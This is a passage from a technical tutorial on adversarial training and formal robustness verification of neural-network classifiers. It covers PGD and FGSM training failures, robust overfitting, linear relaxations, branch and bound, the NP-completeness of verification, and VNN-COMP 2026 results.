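The most serious problem is that PGD may not find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller set in which the point PGD found is the worst, so the update lowers the maximum loss over that set. In the small example network, with ε = 1 around (0, 0), PGD from the centre ends at (−1, −1). That point has the highest loss in a region covering 99.4% of the square. All the counterexamples are in the other 0.6%, which the theorem does not cover.

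### A lower bound on the worst loss

Whatever input the attack finds is in the ball, so

loss at the attacked input ≤ true worst loss in the ball.

Adversarial training lowers the left side of the inequality, but this does not guarantee that the right side also falls. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, contrast this with certified training, which lowers an upper bound instead.

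In the example network, the worst loss is 2.04, at (1, 1), where the network predicts B. The attack from the centre finds a loss of only 0.64, at (−1, −1). This is below 0.69, so the network wrongly appears robust.

Training on (−1, −1) can't correct h2, the unit that causes the error, because h2 is off at that point and the loss there has zero gradient with respect to all of its weights. Training can only raise the logit of A. Suppose it does so by increasing the constant in h1 from 2.2 to 4.2. The attack's loss falls from 0.64 to 0.29, but the true worst loss is still 1.24, and the network still misclassifies (1, 1). If the constant rises above 6, the error disappears, but only because A's logit has grown everywhere. The engineer couldn't tell from the attack's loss when the constant was high enough.

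Random starting points would help a lot here. About 2% of them lead PGD to (1, 1), so over 200 passes the attack would probably find that corner about four times. Each time, h2 would be on and training could correct it. If only 0.01% of starting points led to the error, 200 passes would have a 98% chance of never finding it.

Adversarial training does not guarantee that real networks are robust, for four reasons. The search for adversarial inputs during training can miss the worst one, the network can adapt to a weak search, robustness on training images may not carry over to new images, and an adversary may use a norm or radius that training did not cover.

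### Searches that miss the worst input

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack used in training. With 20 steps of the same size, accuracy fell to 45.8%. So on at least 4% of test images, the 20-step attack found a counterexample that the seven-step attack missed.

Madry et al. had some evidence that PGD wasn't missing much. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. For any one image, 100,000 failures to find such a point show with 95% confidence that PGD would reach one from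 fewer than about 0.003% of starting points. This is strong evidence that PGD will rarely find such a point, but not that the ball contains none.

Their MNIST network shows a limit of the conjecture. After training, its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which scaled a pixel, subtracted a constant and applied a ReLU. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, so it resists small changes there, but its slope there is also zero. When Croce and Hein tested the network at ε = 0.3, it kept 90.57% accuracy under their best gradient attack and 88.56% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The thresholds are probably part of the reason the gradient attack was weaker.

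For very small networks, researchers can calculate exactly how often PGD misses a counterexample. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network against PGD at ε = 0.3 and tested it at ε = 0.1, where 97.66% of images survived PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The true robust accuracy, calculated exactly, was 96.7%, so PGD had missed counterexamples on about one image in a hundred. That gap is small, but this was an easy case, and at ε = 0.3 the exact calculation was too large to finish.

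### Networks that adapt to a weak attack

FGSM needs only one gradient computation, so training with it takes less computation than training with PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained their large CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, it correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples.

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD rises at first, then drops to zero within a couple of passes through the data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. In their main experiment, training with FGSM starting from the original image produced a network with 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under PGD.

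FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. Training can therefore lower the loss without making the network robust, by changing that gradient so that it points to a corner of the ball that the network classifies correctly. In the small example network, the gradient at the centre of the ball already points to such a corner, (−1, −1).

Starting FGSM from a random point in the ball largely fixed the problem. With a step of 1.25ε, Wong and colleagues' network reached 46.06% accuracy under PGD after 12 minutes of training, about the same as with Mądry and colleagues' much slower method. With a step of 2ε, accuracy fell to 0.00% again.

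Researchers disagree about why the random start works. Wong and colleagues thought it made the training examples more varied. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by exactly ε, up or down, or not at all, so training never includes the values in between. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, it tended to find errors at those in-between values. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random start shortens the perturbation, and that FGSM's linear estimate of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. The step sizes fit this explanation. After clipping, a step of ε from a random point gives a perturbation with about 82% of the maximum Euclidean length, and a step of 1.25ε gives about 89%. A step of 2ε always reaches the edge of the ball, so the random start does not shorten the perturbation.

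According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delays the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that, at ε = 16/255, FGSM training with a random start gives 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD.

An engineer can easily detect the collapse by testing for it. After each pass, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly fell. Stopping early raised the accuracy of the network that had reached 0.00%, but only to 38.86%. The check works because PGD is stronger than the attack used in training. If a network had adapted to PGD in the same way, detecting it would require an even stronger attack.

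### Robustness at training images and at new ones

Even if the inner search were perfect, a network could be provably robust at every training image and still fail on new ones. In ordinary training this worry is often minor, because accuracy on new images tends to improve, or at least not get worse, as training continues, but robustness behaves differently. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network that had fitted its training set almost completely even under attack. Its accuracy on test images under the same kind of attack was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training set.

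Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training makes this worse, and named the effect robust overfitting. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and recorded accuracy under PGD throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, about halfway through training, and had fallen to 48.6% by the end. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so an engineer who watched only that number would have seen nothing wrong. They saw the same decline on every dataset they tried:

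| Dataset and perturbation set | Best accuracy under PGD | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, maximum norm, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting are different problems. Testing the training images with a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting, and training with a stronger attack prevents it. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack as in training, but only on new images, so no test on the training set can reveal it. Training with a stronger attack does not prevent robust overfitting.

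Stopping training early was the best simple remedy. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, measured the network's accuracy under attack on them throughout training, and kept the version that did best. This version reached 53.1% accuracy under attack on the test set, close to the 53.3% they would have got by using the test set to choose. Penalties on large weights did no better than stopping early. Larger networks were more robust but still lost much of that robustness by the end of training. The only clear further gain, to 59.8%, came from adding images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

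Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress of the preceding years. TRADES seemed to improve greatly on plain adversarial training largely because its published result, 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, came from a network saved early in training. After full training it reached only 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping scored 57.7% in the same test.

### Other norms and larger radii

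Training against one perturbation set gives no assurance about inputs outside it. A Euclidean ball lies inside the maximum-norm ball of the same radius, but researchers test much larger Euclidean radii. On CIFAR-10 the usual Euclidean radius is 0.5, which lets an adversary change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the maximum-norm limit of 8/255. The maximum-norm ball contains perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, because it lets every value change at once. Neither set contains the other, so even a perfect result for one would leave part of the other untested.

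A network may also learn protections that work up to its training radius but fail soon beyond it. For example, a threshold slightly above 0.3 blocks every change of up to 0.3 to a black pixel but lets a change of 0.5 through. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack at that radius but lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. At ε = 0.5, an adversary can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can keep more than about 11% accuracy, the share of the most common digit.

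They also reported that this network stayed quite accurate under Euclidean attacks with a radius as large as 4.5, although they had never trained it against such attacks. A radius of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 black pixels white. The result probably overstates the network's robustness, because they measured it with PGD, which gets no useful gradient from a pixel below the threshold.

Training for a larger radius tends to lower accuracy. Wong and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for ε = 2/255 and another for ε = 4/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was 60.90% for the first and 55.45% for the second. Under attack, each at the radius it was trained for, accuracy was 43.43% and 30.18%.

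### How well the results have lasted

None of this makes adversarial training a failure. Mądry and colleagues published their results with an invitation to attack the networks, and three years later Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on one of them. They list its reported accuracy as 47.04% and measured 44.04%. The original paper gives 45.8%, and slightly different accuracy on unaltered images, so the figures may come from different copies of the network. Either way, three years of better attacks took two or three points off the result. Other adversarially trained networks held up about as well:

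| Training method | Reported accuracy under attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| FGSM with a random start | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD training with early stopping | 58% | 53.42% |

The last two rows support Rice and colleagues' claim that plain training with early stopping does as well as TRADES.

In the same comparison, one defence fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00% under AutoAttack, and another fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The second defence had reported a result almost 20 points better than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but it was 17 points worse under AutoAttack. It used a fast variant of adversarial training, so using a form of adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust defences were all variations or refinements of Mądry and colleagues'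 method.

The best accuracy under attack has risen considerably since then. In 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with better augmentation and weight averaging. In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with about 94% on unaltered images. They sacrificed much less ordinary accuracy than in 2017, but needed a very large network and many generated training images. The record in 2026 is at least as high, unless a later attack has lowered it. Under known attacks, the 2024 network still misclassifies about one test image in four, and nobody has proved that it is robust on the rest.

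Researchers are still finding changes to the network itself that improve robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) replaced the ReLU with smooth functions and varied their maximum second derivative, which measures how sharply they bend. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when this value was between 4 and 10 with each of three training methods, although the researchers trained each network only once.

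### Attacks that transfer between networks

An adversary who can't see a network's weights can attack a different network and hope that the same altered image fools both. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether adversarial training makes a network a better source for such attacks. They used ImageNet and a maximum-norm radius of 16/255. Each figure is the average accuracy that the target networks kept, so a lower number means that the attacks transferred better:

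| Source of the attack | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained networks were the better source of attacks against both kinds of target, especially against other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that these networks learn similar features and therefore share weaknesses.

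The effect on ordinary targets may depend on the set-up. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, seven-step PGD attacks made on one ordinary network reduced another's accuracy to 0.0%, while attacks made on an adversarially trained network left it at 79.7%. Their results for an adversarially trained target agree with the newer ones. That network kept 86.0% accuracy against attacks made on an ordinary network, 64.2% against attacks made on a separately trained copy, and 50.0% when the same seven-step attack was run on it directly. Someone who tested it only with attacks made on ordinary networks would have thought it almost immune.

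### Mislabelled images planted in the training set

Jung and Szyller designed an audit that looks for weak spots on purpose. They gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 500 in all, and called these images canaries. They chose images that were probably close to a decision boundary, using a reference network and a straight-line estimate of the lowest margin in the ball:

margin at x − ε · (the sum of the absolute slopes of the margin over all pixels).

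Each canary got the label that the reference network ranked second. A new network was then trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, in effect to give that wrong label throughout the ball around each canary.

The trained network predicted the planted label for 337 of the canaries (67.40%). A 20-step PGD attack restored the true class for 91.10% of these images within a radius of 8/255, and for 61.13% within half that radius. A standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary test images that the network classified correctly.

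This doesn't contradict the network's reported accuracy under attack (51.31% with the canaries and 49.43% without them), because that figure is measured on ordinary test images and already allows for failures on about half of them. An adversary in the usual threat model can't plant labels in the training data. A successful attack on a canary moves it to its correct class, which the network has learned to predict for many similar images, so it is probably easier than causing an error. For these reasons, and because Jung and Szyller picked canaries near a boundary, the gap between 91.10% and 36.82% doesn't measure how much the standard test overstates robustness.

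In the audit, only 30 of the 500 canaries both kept their planted label and withstood the attack, although training had attacked every one of them on every pass. With TRADES the number was 175, while accuracy under attack on test images was about the same, at 49.79%. Two networks can therefore look equally robust in a standard test but differ widely in how far they met the training objective at particular training images. Jung and Szyller kept the version of each network that did best under attack on held-out images. Longer training might have fitted more canaries, but it would probably also have caused robust overfitting.

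They ran the same audit on two defences that provide a certified radius for each input. A successful attack within that radius would have contradicted the certificate, and they found none. But the certificates were much weaker at the canaries. For one defence, the average certified radius was 0.0090 at canaries and 0.0459 at ordinary images.

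## Proving the property for a trained network

A verifier tries to prove local robustness by calculating a lower bound on the margin over the perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the property may still hold, because the bound may be lower than the true minimum. Fast methods give loose bounds, and methods that find the exact minimum can take too long to be practical, so most verifiers try the fast methods first.

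The small network shows the difference around (0, 0) at ε = 0.85. There x1 + x2 ranges from −1.7 to 1.7, and h2 switches on above 1.6, so the logit of B is nonzero in part of the square. The network is still locally robust, but this is now harder to prove.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the program takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative one. The highest value works the other way round, and the ReLU is then applied to both ends. The whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice. On the small network it gives:

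- x1 + x2 + 2.2 lies between 0.5 and 3.9, and so does h1
- x1 + x2 − 1.6 lies between −3.3 and 0.1, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.1
- the logit of A lies between 0.25 and 1.95
- the logit of B lies between 0 and 1

The margin is therefore at least 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, which neither proves nor disproves robustness. The logit of A is 0.25 only at (−0.85, −0.85), and the logit of B is 1 only at the opposite corner. The interval bound combines these two values, although no input produces both.

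For ε between 0.8 and 1.1, the interval bound is 17.1 − 21ε, so intervals prove the property for ε up to about 0.814. When ε is 0.8 or less, h2 is off everywhere in the square and the interval bound is exact. In a deep network the errors build up, because each layer's intervals start from the previous layer's overestimates.

### A straight line in place of the ReLU

To do better, a verifier has to account for the fact that A and B depend on the same inputs. It can do this by writing the margin as a linear function of the inputs, whose minimum over a ball is easy to calculate. Only the ReLUs keep the margin from being linear.

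Let z be the sum that goes into a ReLU unit, h the unit's output, and l and u the lowest and highest values of z over the ball. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and h = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and h = 0. Both of these are linear. When l is negative and u is positive, the unit's state is undecided, and the verifier replaces the ReLU with three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

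On a graph of h against z, they enclose a triangle. The ReLU's bent line forms two sides, and a straight line joining its ends forms the third. Every pair of values the unit can produce lies in the triangle, so a bound that holds throughout the triangle also holds for the network. The triangle also contains pairs the unit cannot produce, and these can make the bound too low.

In the small network, h1 is always on at ε = 0.85 and only h2 is undecided, with l = −3.3 and u = 0.1. The third inequality says that h2 is at most (x1 + x2 + 1.7)/34. The margin is therefore at least

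0.5(x1 + x2 + 2.2) − 10(x1 + x2 + 1.7)/34, or about 0.6 + 0.206(x1 + x2).

Its lowest value is 0.25, at x1 + x2 = −1.7, so the network is locally robust.

A relaxation can also help find a counterexample. At ε = 1 the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.9 − 0.5(x1 + x2), which is lowest at (1, 1). The verifier runs the network at that point and gets a margin of −1.9, which refutes the property. PGD from the centre had missed this counterexample because it moved to a different corner.

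### Why the relaxation is exact here and loose in deep networks

The linear bound on the small network equals the true margin at x1 + x2 = −1.7 and at 1.7, because the triangle's third side meets the ReLU at both ends. The true margin is concave between those ends, so its minimum, like the linear bound's, is at one of them. The relaxation therefore gives the exact minimum and proves the property at every radius below 0.9.

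This is luck, and a small change to the network can undo it. Suppose we add two more units, h3 and h4, which both compute ReLU(x1 + x2), and change the logit of A to 0.5 · h1 + h3 − h4. The new units always cancel, so the network's outputs stay the same. But the relaxation allows h3 and h4 to take different values in their triangles. At x1 + x2 = 0 it allows h3 = 0 and h4 = 0.85, and the lower bound on the margin falls from 0.25 to −0.25, so the verifier can no longer prove the property, even though it still holds.

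The relaxation loses precision in a large network because it treats each unit separately, even though the effects of the network's thousands of units partly cancel. It loses more in deeper layers, where l and u are themselves estimates. If they are too far apart, the triangle is larger than necessary, and some units are treated as undecided when they aren't.

Some verifiers use tighter relaxations that link the units to each other. Semidefinite relaxations do this with quadratic constraints, but they take far more computation. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested a linear and a semidefinite verifier on an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, for which at most 48% of the images could have been robust. The linear verifier proved 14% of the images robust and the semidefinite one 22%. Running the linear verifier first and the semidefinite one on the rest proved 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes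 to 72. The semidefinite relaxation is tighter, so in theory it should have proved everything the linear one did, but its solver often failed to converge.

They also show that a network can be robust even when an attempt to prove it fails. For one image of an 8, a semidefinite relaxation with few constraints gave a lower bound of −0.04 on the margin over class 2. Adding constraints raised the bound for the same network and image to 0.18, which is positive and therefore proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction from 8 to 2.

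### Splitting

A verifier can remove the error of a relaxation by considering an undecided unit's two states separately. On the original small network at ε = 0.85, there are two cases:

- If h2 is off, x1 + x2 is at most 1.6 and the margin is 1.1 + 0.5(x1 + x2), which is at least 0.25.
- If h2 is on, x1 + x2 is between 1.6 and 1.7 and the margin is 17.1 − 9.5(x1 + x2), which is at least 0.95.

The exact minimum is the smaller of the two, 0.25. For ε between 0.8 and 1.1, the two minima are 1.1 − ε and 17.1 − 19ε. The second reaches zero first, at ε = 0.9, so the robust radius is 0.9.

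Splitting also works for the version with the cancelling units. If h3 is off, x1 + x2 is at most 0, so h4 is off too. If h3 is on, so is h4. In both cases the two units cancel exactly, and the lower bounds are 0.25 and 0.95.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the bound is lowest, and perhaps on some attacked inputs. If one has a margin of zero or less, the property is refuted.
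3. Otherwise, pick an undecided unit and make two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Repeat the procedure on each subproblem. The property holds if every subproblem ends in a proof.

This method is complete for ReLU networks. Once every unit is decided, the network is linear and the bound is exact, so the search always ends. But n undecided units can produce up to 2^n subproblems. The 2018 paper *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* concluded that this growth made the exact verifiers of its time too slow even for medium-sized networks. The actual number of subproblems depends on how early the bounds become positive, and choosing well which unit to split can greatly reduce it.

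A verifier can also split the inputs by cutting the ball into smaller boxes. This works well when there are few inputs. With 3,072 pixel values, halving the range of each one once would produce 2^3,072 boxes.

### Mixed-integer and SMT encodings

Instead of writing a search of their own, researchers can hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an undecided unit, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

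h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · a, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These inequalities force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver then minimises the margin. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe exactly the triangle from the linear relaxation. Mixed-integer solvers start from this relaxation and then split on the variables that must be whole numbers, so they also use branch and bound.

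*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used this encoding on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for robustness in various ways. It found a counterexample for every image where PGD had found one, and for some where PGD had failed. PGD missed a larger share at larger radii. For two of the networks, checking the full test set took about 10 hours on eight processors. But an exact method isn't always the best choice. On another network, the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on 372 images that a semidefinite verifier had certified.

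SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. Reluplex, from 2017, adapted an SMT solver to ReLU networks. It treats z and h as separate variables and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two states only if that unit needs repeated repairs. Many units never need a split. Marabou, the verifier that Casadio and colleagues used, is Reluplex's successor.

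NeuralSAT, a newer tool, uses another idea from logic solvers. When it shows that a combination of unit states can't contain a counterexample, it records a rule that excludes that combination, so it doesn't examine the combination again elsewhere in the search.

### How α,β-CROWN combines bounds with splitting

α,β-CROWN has a fast way of calculating linear bounds and uses it inside branch and bound. It starts from the margin and works backwards through the network, replacing each unit's output with a linear expression in the layer before it, until only the inputs remain. It can do this for many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

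When a unit raises the margin, the program needs a line that bounds the unit's output from below. The bound h ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1, so the program can search for the α that gives the best bound on the margin. On the small network with the cancelling units, α = 0 for h3 gives a lower bound of −0.75 and α = 1 gives −1.45. The best choice, about 0.29, gives −0.25. The program improves the slopes by following the gradient, and it can stop at any time because every α in this range gives a correct bound.

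The β in the name is a coefficient used to handle splits. In the subproblem where h3 is on, x1 + x2 is at least 0, so for any β of 0 or more, subtracting β(x1 + x2) from a lower bound gives another lower bound. The program can then ignore the condition and minimise over the whole square, which is easy. If the program updates nothing else, the best β raises the bound from −1.45 to −0.25. To prove the property, it also has to recalculate the range of h4 using the new condition, which shows that h4 is on and that the two units cancel.

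The main addition to α,β-CROWN for the previous year's contest was recalculating ranges inside subproblems. This more than halved the running time on one set of control problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude some impossible combinations of unit values. On smaller networks, it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

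### Why the problem is NP-complete

None of these methods is fast on every network, and probably no method is, because deciding whether a ball contains a counterexample is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved this in 2017. It means the problem is in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a certificate that is quick to check, and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. Here the certificate is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Robustness is the "no" answer, which is why Wurm calls deciding it co-NP-complete.

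The proof turns a logic formula into a network. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or not b) and (a or not b),

which is true only if a is true and b is false. Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false, and let the network's two inputs be any numbers between 0 and 1. This square is the ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5) in the maximum norm. Each clause gets one unit:

- a or b: ReLU(1 − a − b)
- not a or not b: ReLU(a + b − 1)
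- a or not b: ReLU(b − a)

When each input is 0 or 1, each unit is 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false. But all three units are also 0 at (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't make each variable true or false. So for each variable the network adds a penalty, such as ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1. The logit of A is the sum of the clause units and the penalties, and the logit of B is always 0.5.

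At (1, 0) the logit of A is 0, so the network predicts B, and this counterexample is the formula's solution. If we add a fourth clause, "not a or b", the formula has no solution, and the logit of A is at least 1 everywhere in the square. The same holds for any formula without a solution. If we round an input to the nearest zeros and ones, some clause is false at the rounded point. Moving a total distance d back to the input lowers that clause's unit by at most d and adds d in penalties, so the logit stays at least 1. The network is therefore locally robust exactly when the formula has no solution, and a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly decide whether any formula has a solution.

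The SAT ReLU benchmark in the VNN-COMP contest works this way. Ladner and colleagues describe it as turning a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, the same number as in the construction above. The clauses and the penalties have separate outputs. The designers know in advance which formulas have a solution, so the benchmark can catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

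The network above has only one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even without depth. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any input region that isn't flat. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) finds that exact verification stays hard after random changes to the weights, so the hardness doesn't depend on finely tuned weights.

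Still, NP-completeness describes only the worst case. Four tools in the 2026 contest solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, even though the formulas have up to 100 variables and therefore up to 2^100 possible assignments.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Many stronger statements about the difficulty of verification relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of solving formulas with three literals per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. AI models refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm runs in roughly exp(n/√(log n)) time, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm, with a machine-checked proof.

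The problem is still NP-complete, because that result doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The new running times are still far from polynomial, and whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial algorithm remains open. But exponential lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis can no longer be relied on. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studied how the difficulty of a ReLU verification problem grows with the number of inputs and layers. Under the hypothesis, the exponent in the running time had to grow with the square of their sum, so the known algorithms were close to the best possible. They may still be close to the best possible, but there is no longer a proof of this.

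This will not make any verifier faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store.

### The 2026 competition

The best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice comes from VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer costs 150. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get a proportion of that. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, some of which concerned power grids or aircraft control instead of image classification. These are the top six of the 13 tools, together with SuperSimple, which came ninth:

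| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Vibecheck was new, and its two developers had produced it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

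SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then linear bounds, without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Attacks alone can therefore refute many false claims, but most of the proofs needed more than a single relaxation. The ReluSplitter benchmark is designed to make a single relaxation less effective. It rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided units, much as the cancelling units did above. α,β-CROWN proved 96 of its instances, while SuperSimple proved 28.

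Verification has become much faster for small networks. Reluplex was first tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. In those tests, a single property could take days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each.

α,β-CROWN left 208 instances undecided and lost points for one incorrect result. Of the undecided instances, 199 came from just six benchmarks, all of them about image classifiers. It decided 177 of 200 on a TinyImageNet network with 3.6 million parameters and 160 of 200 on two slightly different CIFAR-100 networks. It also timed out on many networks whose training was meant to make proofs easier. These shares aren't certified accuracies. The organisers of several benchmarks had removed images that a simple verifier could already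 prove, so the remaining ones were harder than average.

The winner left the most instances undecided on a benchmark of two vision transformers. A transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. This involves products and exponentials as well as ReLUs, so splitting units into "on" and "off" isn't enough. The two networks had two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, about a thousandth as many as ViT-B/16. At ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances and Vibecheck proved 111.

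Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but there is reason to doubt them. It proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The benchmark's designers had also removed images for which they found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

At the other extreme, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The perturbations ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A change to one pixel probably leaves most of the units in the same state, which would make even a large network nearly linear over the perturbation set.

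### Adversarially trained networks

Networks trained with PGD resist attacks well but are among the hardest to verify, because so many of their units are undecided. The unit in the introduction's example, which sums 3,072 pixel values, can move by about 4.8 in either direction at ε = 8/255, so it is undecided unless its value at the original image is further than that from zero. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the inputs that the attack finds, but it does not reward units for staying on or off throughout the ball. The network can classify every input in the ball correctly because many large effects cancel, and relaxations handle such cancellation badly.

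Researchers noticed this early. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) could prove nothing about its adversarially trained networks except that at most 100% of the images could be misclassified. The problem remains with today's tools. As the introduction mentioned, Melis and colleagues couldn't prove any of ten images robust on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained only on attacked images. Their verifier was α,β-CROWN, and it did no better on the other four networks that they trained against PGD:

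| Dataset and ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved robust, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 |

They report a certified accuracy of approximately zero for all five. Ten images are too few to establish that, since ten failures in a row are compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%. On TinyImageNet, only about three images in ten survive AutoAttack, so few could have been proved robust. The MNIST results are much stronger evidence, because nearly every image survives the attacks at ε = 0.1, yet the best verifier in the field couldn't prove any of the ten robust.

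By contrast, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided every instance for the two small adversarially trained networks in the contest's safeNLP benchmark. These are sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, which the benchmark's designers trained with PGD on boxes around groups of paraphrases. Both verifiers proved 418 of the 1,080 instances and refuted the other 662, with 20 seconds allowed for each instance. SuperSimple also found counterexamples for 662, so its attack missed none, but its linear bounds proved only 161 of the other 418. Without splitting, the remaining 257 true claims would have looked the same as claims that a better attack might refute.

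## Building classifiers whose robustness can be proved

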